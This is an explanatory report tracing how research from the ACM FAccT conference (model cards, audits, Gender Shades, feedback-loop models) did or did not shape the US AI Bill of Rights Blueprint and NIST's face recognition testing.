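# ACM FAccT's influence on AI policy: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST and the EU AI Act

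## What is FAccT, and how can a research conference shape policy?

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic conference on the social effects of computing systems. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, sponsors it. Researchers who publish there study, for example, whether software that ranks job applicants makes more errors for some groups than others, and who should be held responsible for those errors. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counted 942 papers published at the conference from 2018 to July 2025.

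Supporters often credit FAccT with shaping AI policy. We can test this claim against three policies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The EU AI Act is binding law and imposes documentation and assessment duties.

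A policy can resemble FAccT research without having been influenced by it. Many of the field's ideas have older sources in product safety, medicine and finance, and governments were worrying about biased software before the conference existed. In June 2023 FAccT's leaders told policymakers that years of research had already produced the tools they needed. The organisers of a 2026 FAccT tutorial were more cautious, writing that policymakers often cannot use academic papers, so even policy-relevant research may have little influence on real decisions.

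### From workshop to conference

FAccT grew out of a one-day workshop, known as FAT/ML, which Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised at a large machine-learning conference in Montreal on 12 December 2014. The workshop was partly a response to a White House report on "big data", the result of a 90-day review that President Obama had ordered that January. The report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and called for more technical expertise and research on the problem. "Our workshop takes up this call," the organisers wrote in the programme, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. They asked researchers, among other things, how to test existing software for compliance with a policy.

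The White House helped to set the field's agenda eight years before it published the Blueprint, so similarities between that agenda and the Blueprint may partly reflect a concern that began in government. Researchers and officials also met in person from the start. mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), an attendee's blog post, describes a gathering of people from law, computer science and policy circles.

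The first full conference, then called FAT*, was held at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018 and drew on several such workshops. It joined the ACM in 2019 (Shin, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, 2020) and became FAccT right after the 2020 meeting in Barcelona. That meeting added a track for the social sciences and humanities. A member of the track's committee wrote on the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list that FAT* had until then been primarily a conference of computer science and law. The newcomers wanted more than a "computational tweak" to biased systems and pressed for a sociotechnical view, which treats a system as the software together with the people, institutions and setting in which it works.

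### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short report, one or two pages long, that accompanies a trained machine-learning model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format and presented it at FAT* 2019. Developers at the time released models with little information about where they worked badly, and users often discovered the errors only after harm had occurred. The proposed card has nine sections:

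- Model details: who built the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence and a contact address.
- Intended use: the main uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the chosen measures of performance and the thresholds for decisions.
- Evaluation data: the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any processing.
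- Training data: the same information where the developer can give it, and a minimum where not.
- Quantitative analyses: test results for each group separately and for combinations of groups.
- Ethical considerations.
- Caveats and recommendations.

The quantitative section is the distinctive part. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need to evaluate combined groups with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries and Black men for factory work, so the judges saw no discrimination against Black women, even though all the secretaries were white. Similarly, a face classifier may do tolerably well on average for women and for darker-skinned people, but still fail on darker-skinned women.

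Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would suggest questions for regulators to ask. But the cards were voluntary, and were not meant to force companies to reveal proprietary training methods. Developers still adopted them widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them.

Datasheets do a similar job for the data a model learns from. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) sets out questions in seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what others should and should not use it for, how the creators will distribute it, and who will maintain it. If the data concern people, the creators must also say whether those people knew about the collection, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw.

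Datasheets came from a draft that Timnit Gebru and colleagues posted online in March 2018, not from the conference, and FAT* authors were still citing it as a preprint in 2020. The researchers overlap, though, since Gebru also co-wrote the model card paper and *Gender Shades*, a study of face-analysis software presented at the first FAT*. Crediting "FAccT" with datasheets therefore means crediting a circle of researchers, which is a looser claim than crediting the conference.

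Gebru and colleagues spent about a year revising the questions with product teams, civil servants and lawyers. On legal advice, they replaced explicit questions about compliance with regulations with factual ones, so that engineers would not have to make legal judgments. Microsoft, Google and IBM soon began internal trials of the format without the explicit legal questions.

### Internal audits and impact assessments

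An algorithmic audit is a structured check of an AI system against stated criteria. Outsiders carried out the best-known early audits, usually after a system's release and with access only to its outputs. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., FAT* 2020) proposed that companies also audit their own systems before launch, using employees who can see the training data and the unfinished models. The paper, written mostly by Google employees, illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy and two imaginary products: a tool that screens for child abuse, and a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

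The audit begins with scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could hurt, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The product team supplies its requirements and a statement of the principles it has promised to follow.

In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who is responsible for what and interview the engineers. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineer's list of the ways a design could go wrong. For the child abuse tool, the list includes false alarms, which may break up a family, and missed cases, which may leave a child injured or dead.

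The third stage is artifact (document) collection. The auditors work through a checklist of the records that development should have produced, including model cards and datasheets. If any are missing, the auditors may write them or require the product team to do so.

The auditors then test the system with inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on fixes with the engineers, and compile a file that an outsider could use to reconstruct the main decisions. The photo booth goes ahead with more varied training data and a setting that lets users opt in, while the child abuse screening tool may be delayed or dropped.

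Raji and colleagues acknowledged that this arrangement is weak because the auditors work for the company they are auditing. They warned that an audit could become reputation management, and noted that in aviation or pharmaceuticals internal audits are only one part of a larger system of required checks. Their procedure also does not specify which systems need an audit. A legislator who wanted to make the procedure compulsory would have to decide that and set a firmer standard than a company's own principles.

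They were equally open about their sources. They took the checklists and the failure analysis from aerospace and safety engineering, and the auditors' free access to staff and records from finance. They adapted the final file from the "design history file" that medical device makers keep under US rules requiring them to document how they control risk during design.

Algorithmic impact assessments also have mixed origins. An assessment is a written account of whom a system may harm and how, made before or during its use. In the Raji framework, auditors identify the likely social, economic and cultural harms and then judge how severe they would be in the particular setting. This approach adapts the social impact assessment, an established method for judging how a new development, programme or policy will affect a community. European data-protection law had its own impact assessment, and the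 datasheet questions refer to that kind of analysis as something a dataset's creators might already have done. FAccT authors helped adapt the method to AI, but governments could also have found impact assessments elsewhere.

### What the field studied

Most early FAccT papers did not discuss regulation. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) sorted all 224 papers and extended abstracts from the 2018 to 2021 proceedings into topics by hand. They also checked the pattern with software that groups papers by vocabulary and by citations, and surveyed the community. Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers and accountability in 26%, or about 58 papers. The accountability papers centred on what they call self-governance, chiefly technical auditing tools and industry standards, and were "largely silent" on regulation and ways to enforce it. Only about a tenth of all the papers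 were classified under law.

The survey evidence is much weaker. Laufer and colleagues wrote to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. They generally thought that FAccT's effect on the world was smaller than it should have been, and some feared that companies would adopt its methods as cover for existing practice. Because only 6.5% responded and the respondents were self-selected, the survey shows some of the complaints people have about FAccT but doesn't reliably show how common they are.

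The finding about the papers is firmer, but it does not refute the claim of influence, because a regulator can make a voluntary tool mandatory regardless of what its inventors wrote about enforcement. The finding does suggest a limit on the kind of influence to expect. FAccT papers offered forms, tests and vocabulary but much less on penalties, inspectors or legal thresholds, so those parts of a policy probably came from somewhere else. The sample also ends in 2021, before any of the three policies was final, and accountability was a growing theme in each year of it.

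Later studies of the field have mostly covered other topics. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) examined how far the research in 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 was Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed 43 papers from FAccT and a sister conference and highlighted two that examined AI policy, one of them on the draft EU AI Act. Laufer and colleagues had called for more research on real-world impact, and *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) studied it by tracing papers into patents and computer code. None of these studies counts the FAccT papers that policy documents cite.

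### Routes from research to policy

Researchers can shape policy most directly by taking government jobs. Sorelle Friedler, a co-founder of the conference, worked at OSTP, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian advised the White House on the Blueprint. Sarah Myers West, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, was a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Friedler and Myers West later helped run a session at FAccT 2023 on how researchers could join current policy debates.

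Officials may also read the research and cite it. This route is the easiest to trace, but policy documents rarely cite research in any field. Overton, a company that indexes policy documents, reports two estimates of the share of academic papers that such documents ever cite: 3.9% from Fang and colleagues in 2020, and 5.8% from Pinheiro and colleagues in 2021. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), only 4.7% of government documents in Overton's database cite any scholarship, compared with 31.0% of think-tank documents. Research may therefore reach a ministry through a think tank's report without being cited in the ministry's own documents.

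Finally, a community can lobby, as FAccT did in June 2023 when it published a statement on AI harms and policy during its annual meeting in Chicago. The five members of FAccT's executive committee signed it, and more than 250 other people eventually did too, including Friedler, Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the lead author of the audit paper. VentureBeat pointed out that two of the signers, Venkatasubramanian and Alondra Nelson, had worked in the White House. Nelson, a former acting head of OSTP, had left the administration that February.

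The signers wrote that their research had long anticipated the harms of AI, from biased algorithms that deny people health care to language models that spread misinformation. They added that this research also showed how to design, audit or resist such systems. "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future," they wrote, and asked policymakers to "fully deploy them".

The FAccT signers focused on present harms and existing remedies, unlike other appeals that spring. A few weeks earlier, prominent AI researchers and company heads had signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and in March an open letter had called for a six-month pause in developing systems beyond OpenAI's GPT-4. The two camps were not entirely separate, since the FAccT signers included Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

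The statement is weak evidence of influence. It named no bill, agency or rule, and it came after both the Blueprint and the first AI RMF, so it cannot have shaped either. Its best-connected signers were former officials pressing for more of a policy they had helped to make.

### Four tests of influence

Four tests help to distinguish policies that FAccT influenced from those that only resemble its research. The first is authorship, meaning whether people from the FAccT community wrote the policy or held a post from which they could direct the writing. Anyone who has published at the conference has a tie to the community, but signing its statement doesn't count as writing a policy. Even clear authorship is limited evidence of FAccT's influence, because officials bring many ideas to the job and answer to superiors.

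The second test is whether a FAccT paper is cited in the policy or in the official documents behind it. A citation shows that someone in government knew the work. It is stronger evidence of influence when it supports a specific requirement than when it appears in a long list of background reading. Governments cite so few sources that a missing citation is almost no evidence against influence.

The third test is shared wording, which is stronger evidence when the words are unusual. A rule that asked for results by "intersectional" group would suggest influence from the model card paper or its readers. Every model card also has a section titled "Intended use", but that phrase in a rule would not suggest the same influence, because medical-device regulation had long used it.

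The last test is whether another source explains the rule just as well. In 1998, two decades before model cards, the US Food and Drug Administration required drug makers to break down clinical-trial results by age, race and gender. An official who knew that rule could have asked AI developers for the same breakdown without reading a FAccT paper.

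## How much did FAccT shape the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?

People from the FAccT community helped write the Blueprint, but it cites almost none of the conference's papers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's 73-page *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) does not name its authors, so the evidence of who shaped it comes from its list of consultations, its endnotes and one drafter's account.

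### How OSTP wrote it

On 8 October 2021 OSTP's director, Eric Lander, and his deputy for science and society, Alondra Nelson, published an opinion article in *Wired* arguing that Americans needed a bill of rights for an AI-powered world. The same day OSTP asked the public for information on biometric technologies, such as face recognition. It received 130 responses, including some from companies such as Clearview AI and Palantir, from civil-liberties groups, and from the US Technology Policy Committee of the ACM, which sponsors FAccT. Joy Buolamwini, who wrote *Gender Shades* with Timnit Gebru, also responded.

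OSTP then held two listening sessions for about 300 people, met privately with companies and campaigners, and co-hosted six public panels. Several of the 32 panellists had close ties to FAccT. Gebru spoke on AI and democratic values, and Christo Wilson, who had edited the conference's 2018 proceedings with Sorelle Friedler, spoke on equal opportunity. But the panels also included the heads of a hiring-software company and an identity-checking company. The criminal justice panel included both the statistician Kristian Lum and Sean Malinowski, a co-author of field trials of PredPol, a crime-prediction program Lum had criticised.

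Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was assistant director for science and justice at OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022, leaving about two months before the Blueprint came out. Hendrix (2022) introduced him as someone who "had a hand in writing it" in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an interview published a week after the release. Venkatasubramanian was one of several co-authors under Nelson's leadership, and he spoke of "a whole team of us".

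Friedler was assistant director for data and democracy, and Rashida Richardson, a lawyer, was senior policy adviser in the same area. Friedler, Richardson, Nelson and Venkatasubramanian each opened at least one of the panels. The Blueprint does not credit particular passages to anyone, and the team did not have final say over the text. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that it took time to make sure everyone in the government was comfortable with it.

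The Blueprint passes the authorship test because a co-founder of the conference and another of its regular authors held posts from which they could influence the drafting. The test does not establish what they contributed to the text.

### Five principles and a technical companion

The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whether or not it uses AI. It has five principles:

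- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult the people affected, test a system before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: systems should not contribute to "unjustified different treatment or impacts" on legally protected groups.
- Data privacy: organisations should collect only the data they need and respect people's decisions about its use.
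- Notice and explanation: people should know when a system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human who can fix errors.

The principles alone are poor evidence of FAccT's influence. OSTP linked them to a 1973 federal report on computer records and said they were consistent with principles the OECD adopted in 2019 and an executive order President Trump issued in 2020. Venkatasubramanian called them "very natural things" and was surprised that anyone had to state them.

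The technical companion takes up most of the document and is more revealing. It covers each principle in three parts: why it matters, what people should expect of automated systems, and how to put it into practice. Under algorithmic discrimination, for example, the first part describes a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The second explains how to test for and correct such problems. The third includes a health-care algorithm that used past spending to predict medical need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose care had cost less. Researchers reduced the bias by predicting illness or avoidable emergency costs instead.

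Three of OSTP's demands in the companion overlap with FAccT research. OSTP wanted developers to report error rates for each demographic group, as a model card does. It did not explicitly ask for error rates for combinations of groups, the more distinctive part of the model card proposal. OSTP could equally have taken the idea of a simple breakdown by group from the older drug-trial rules.

OSTP also wanted independent evaluation, which went further than the internal audit Raji and colleagues had proposed. It said that researchers, journalists and outside auditors should get access to the full system, and that companies should not revoke that access without a reasonable justification. *Gender Shades* had shown what outsiders could find, but OSTP cited car safety as a precedent.

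The last of these demands was for an algorithmic impact assessment, made public whenever possible. It should report the results of consultation and disparity testing, any remaining disparities and what the organisation had done about them. OSTP also wanted it to state who performed the assessment, who evaluated the system and how the organisation would correct any problems.

The companion's vocabulary is stronger evidence than these general demands. OSTP asked for tests of "subgroup parity" and "calibration". Parity tests compare results across groups, while calibration tests check whether a score means the same thing for each group. If a program gives people a 70% risk score, about 70% of them should have the predicted outcome, whatever their race. A lawyer working only from civil-rights statutes would be unlikely to choose these terms. They point to fairness research, but not to FAccT in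 particular, because researchers also used them at other conferences and in journals.

### What the endnotes cite

Of the 115 endnotes, only number 89 cites a paper from the conference's proceedings, the one on model cards. OSTP mentioned model cards, after a similar framework from the non-profit Partnership on AI, as an example of how companies were already telling the public about their systems. It did not cite the paper to support any of its demands.

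Most of the other sources are news stories, government documents and reports by campaign groups and research institutes. OSTP cited only journalism for four of its six examples of unsafe or ineffective systems.

Counting the Blueprint's citations of FAccT papers can miss work that FAccT researchers published elsewhere. Endnote 50, on impact assessments, lists four proposals, including a 2021 report by Emanuel Moss and four colleagues for the research institute Data & Society. The same five researchers had presented a paper on impact assessments at FAccT that year, but OSTP cited the institute's report. The endnote also lists a law journal article by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, another FAccT author. These citations are good evidence that officials knew the researchers' ideas, but they only weakly suggest that the conference itself mattered.

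### Predictive policing and the feedback loop

One of OSTP's examples of an unsafe system was an algorithm that kept sending police to neighbourhoods they already visited, even when crime was higher elsewhere. OSTP blamed a feedback loop and cited a 2016 article by Lum and William Isaac in the statistics magazine *Significance* and an investigation by the news site The Markup.

Lum and Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into PredPol's published algorithm. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys suggested that people of all races used drugs at similar rates. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not examine actual predictions made for a police force. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum wrote only that such software "may amplify"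 existing bias. OSTP's description makes the simulation's results sound as if they were observed in actual policing.

PredPol's founders did their own study with Los Angeles data two years later. According to The Markup, they found about the same rate of arrests of people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This would mean the software was no worse than existing practice, but it wouldn't show that existing practice was fair.

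*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) built on Lum and Isaac's work and proved why the feedback loop occurs. The paper appeared at the first FAT* in 2018, and Venkatasubramanian was one of its five authors.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" describes a model with one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. Nobody records crime in the other area that day.

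Suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 48% of them to A and 52% to B. In the urn model, an officer draws a ball to decide where to go, with black meaning B, and adds a ball of the same color after finding a crime. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, about 52% of the new balls will at first be black. Once 52% of all the balls are black, the officer also visits B more often, so about 55% of new balls are black. The effect compounds until the officer always goes to B.

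In symbols, let n be the number of balls for an area and λ its crime rate. The next new ball belongs to A with probability

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

The right answer is λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B), which depends only on the crime rates. The ball counts distort it because they record where the police have already been. Even if the two crime rates are equal, the system does not learn this, and its long-run division of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start.

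Ensign and colleagues then simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods, using Lum and Isaac's data. Dividing patrols by estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of them to the first neighbourhood, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled areas. If police spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and find one crime a day in both, they will record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine in each, which correctly shows equal crime. In simulations, this correction brought the division of patrols close to the correct one. But it assumes that police and residents record crime accurately, and the researchers acknowledged that it might fail otherwise.

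OSTP did not cite this paper, even though two of its authors were on the staff. It told developers to treat data derived from earlier algorithmic outputs as "potentially high-risk inputs" that might cause feedback loops, and to validate such data carefully. The warning fits the paper well, but OSTP did not recommend the paper's correction, and officials could have learned of the problem from Lum and Isaac's article or from Lum herself. The two authors' presence at OSTP makes FAccT's influence on this passage likely but does not prove it.

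### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral rule has very different results for different groups. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, when it stopped an employer from requiring diplomas and intelligence-test scores that correlated strongly with race.

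The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, uses a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects 30 of 100 women who apply and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, and their ratio is 0.6. This is below 0.8, so the result suggests disparate impact. The employer would have to select 40 women to reach the threshold.

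*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned this rule into a test for data. Venkatasubramanian was again a co-author, and the work appeared at a data-mining conference in 2015, three years before the first FAT*. The paper addresses proxies, which are pieces of information that indirectly reveal a person's group. If an employer deletes gender from its records, a program may still be able to infer it from other details.

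Feldman and colleagues proposed testing how well a program can guess each person's group from the remaining data. They measured this by averaging the error rates for the two groups, which gives 50% for random guessing. In the hiring example, someone could guess that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. The guess is wrong for 50% of the men and 30% of the women, an average of 40%, so the selections reveal something about gender.

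They proved that a dataset allows disparate impact exactly when someone can guess the group with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. Here β is 0.3, so the threshold is 46.25%. They also showed how to alter the data so that nobody can infer the group, while keeping much of the useful information.

The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide to the law. Feldman and colleagues noted that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", and that an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises computer scientists for treating the rule as the legal test. A claimant must choose a suitable comparison population and show a causal link, and the paper argues that tests of statistical significance are usually better evidence than the four-fifths ratio.

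OSTP avoided this mistake, since the Blueprint contains no four-fifths threshold. It calls for a "broad set of measures", and for a written justification if an organisation keeps using a system that disadvantages a group. It also calls for developers to compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. These provisions closely follow discrimination law, in which an employer must justify a disparity and may still lose the case if a less harmful alternative exists.

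The passage on proxies is closer to the 2015 work but less demanding. OSTP told developers to look for correlations between demographic information and the attributes in their data, and to remove any proxies they found. Several attributes may each correlate weakly with gender and still reveal it in combination. Feldman and colleagues' test can detect this, but checking one attribute at a time may not. Venkatasubramanian and Friedler evidently brought long experience of the subject to OSTP, but most of the Blueprint's material on disparate impact could have come from civil-rights lawyers.

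### From the Blueprint to orders and state laws

OSTP stated that the Blueprint was non-binding and did not constitute government policy. The Blueprint's principles did not limit any lawful activity of law enforcement or intelligence agencies, and police could withhold notice of a system to protect their sources and methods. Police forces therefore had ample room to ignore the principles on predictive policing, even though OSTP gave it as an example of harm and listed it among the systems to which they should apply.

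Later federal policy drew on the Blueprint. In February 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, which directed agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination and defined the term in nearly the same words as the Blueprint. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, made several of the Blueprint's expectations compulsory for the government's own AI. Agencies whose systems affected people's rights had to assess the impact, test for discrimination and offer human review, unless they obtained a waiver.

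State legislators borrowed the language too. A 2023 California bill, AB 331, used OSTP's phrase about "unjustified" treatment almost unchanged, but did not pass. In May 2024, Colorado enacted a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending, and to carry out impact assessments. It covered "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, which ties the term "algorithmic discrimination" more closely to existing law. The legislature later postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026.

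The wording of these texts makes the Blueprint's influence fairly clear. FAccT's influence is less direct, because the texts borrowed mainly a legal definition from the Blueprint.

Federal departments showed much less sign of influence. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) searched the public records of 15 departments for the first year after the Blueprint was published. Twelve had done work that fitted at least one of its principles, but only five named it. Much of the work had begun earlier or had another cause. The health department, for example, had published an AI strategy in January 2021, and the Treasury appointed a responsible-AI official to comply with Trump's 2020 order. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint had "a limited to non-existent impact" across the departments.

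They also acknowledged that officials may follow a document without naming it, and that finding such cases would require interviews. Their study left out independent agencies and private companies, and it covered only the first year, which ended before the March 2024 rules. In October 2022, when Hendrix suggested that the federal government was the Blueprint's only audience, Venkatasubramanian had already answered that the target was broader. He compared the Blueprint's safeguards to seat belts, which let people drive faster safely, and said that many of the practices were already in use somewhere. This is a reasonable defence of the Blueprint as a guide, but it makes its own effect harder to isolate.

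### The reversal since January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14091 and Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced the rules for agencies. The new version dropped the separate duties on algorithmic discrimination. It kept the procedures that had supported the anti-discrimination policy and that most resemble FAccT research: testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" AI.

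The same month, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In another order, in December 2025, he singled out Colorado's law for criticism, arguing that the law might force AI models to produce false results.

In July 2026 the Education Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules on race and national origin. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026) reported that the department would no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination was intentional. This matters for software because a school can buy a program that wrongly flags Black students more often than others without anyone intending it.

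In December the department also withdrew Biden-era guidance on AI bias in schools (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). It was one of 118 guidance documents the department rescinded (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). The department argued the move would curb federal overreach, while one expert expected it to confuse schools.

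## What did NIST take from FAccT research on bias and risk?

NIST adopted a sociotechnical view of bias that FAccT researchers had argued for, along with some of their advice on testing and documentation. But it began testing face recognition software before the conference existed, and it modelled the AI RMF on its own earlier frameworks.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a benchmark NIST released in 2015. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted three as lighter and three as darker.

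The programs made these errors:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A single accuracy figure would have hidden this pattern. Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women.

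The gap might have been due to worse photographs from the African parliaments, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and high-resolution. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there except on darker-skinned women, for whom its error rate was 23.8%. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that skin colour itself caused the errors. They suggested that the training data might have lacked certain facial shapes or styles of presentation more common among darker-skinned people.

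Buolamwini and Gebru called for companies to report accuracy for each subgroup. NIST had already done some of this work. In 2015 it tested nine sex-classification algorithms and found them 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on female faces. It also compared accuracy for people from ten places, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. Buolamwini and Gebru followed NIST's method of measuring accuracy and filled that gap, so in this case their paper built on NIST's research.

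### NIST's 2019 study of face recognition

In December 2019 NIST published a much larger study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, in which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

The programs in *Gender Shades* labeled the sex of the person in a single photograph, while these algorithms compared two photographs to determine whether they showed the same person. A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can fail to match two photographs of the same person, which is a false negative, or match photographs of two different people, which is a false positive.

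False positives varied most between groups, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negatives usually varied by a factor of less than three. In the application photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as common among women as among men. Some Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests the training data mattered, although Grother and colleagues did not test for causes.

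A group can also have a higher rate of one error and a lower rate of the other. In the mugshots, Black people had more false positives than white people but the lowest rate of false negatives. Someone who calls an algorithm "less accurate" for a group therefore needs to say which error they mean.

An operator can't easily remove a gap in false-positive rates by adjusting the threshold. Suppose it sets the threshold to allow one false match in 5,000 comparisons, then discovers that the rate for one group is one in 1,000. It can raise the threshold until that group's rate is acceptable, but the algorithm will then miss more true matches for everyone.

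Grother and colleagues cited the *Gender Shades* research through Buolamwini's 2017 master's thesis, which MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page lists separately from the conference paper. None of the NIST study's 42 references is a FAT* paper.

*Gender Shades* was one of several reasons for NIST's face recognition study. Grother and colleagues wrote that they wanted to "quantify analogous effects in face recognition algorithms", and complained that people were using research on sex classification as evidence about recognition. A Georgetown University report had also raised concerns about police use of the technology, and researchers had published evidence of demographic gaps in 2012. NIST had known about age and sex effects by 2003 and had regularly reported demographic results since 2017. *Gender Shades* probably made the study more urgent, but NIST already had the methods and the data.

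### Demographic gaps in the latest tests

Face recognition is now far more accurate overall, but most algorithms still work less well for some groups. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) described an algorithm submitted in 2023 that falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

Some algorithms have much smaller gaps than others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, compares algorithms' results when searching a large database. One algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women. Another kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women. The database contained about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gives an algorithm more chances to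 make a false match, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page lists each algorithm's best and worst false-match rates across 50 groups that combine five regions, five age ranges and two sexes. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted this kind of combined-group testing, and NIST does it on a larger scale. NIST's terminology, however, comes from biometrics. It prefers "demographic differential" to "bias", which it considers ambiguous, and summarises the gaps with two measures from a 2024 international standard. One divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 16 errors per 100,000 comparisons, the geometric mean is 2 and the result is 8.

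Better algorithms would not prevent every harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026 that involved a mistaken match. Officers could have caught the software's mistake in the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

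### Bias outside the software

FAT* researchers had criticised their own field for ignoring such problems. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that computer scientists often define a system too narrowly. Programmers routinely treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. This is useful for writing software, but fairness depends on the people and institutions outside the box. They described five "traps":

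- Framing: researchers leave out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair. They may make a risk score fair on paper, for example, but ignore how judges respond to it.
- Portability: developers reuse a tool in a setting for which it was not designed.
- Formalism: researchers reduce fairness to a formula, although people disagree about its meaning and may care about the procedure as much as the result.
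- Ripple effect: developers overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- Solutionism: developers assume that the best answer must involve technology.

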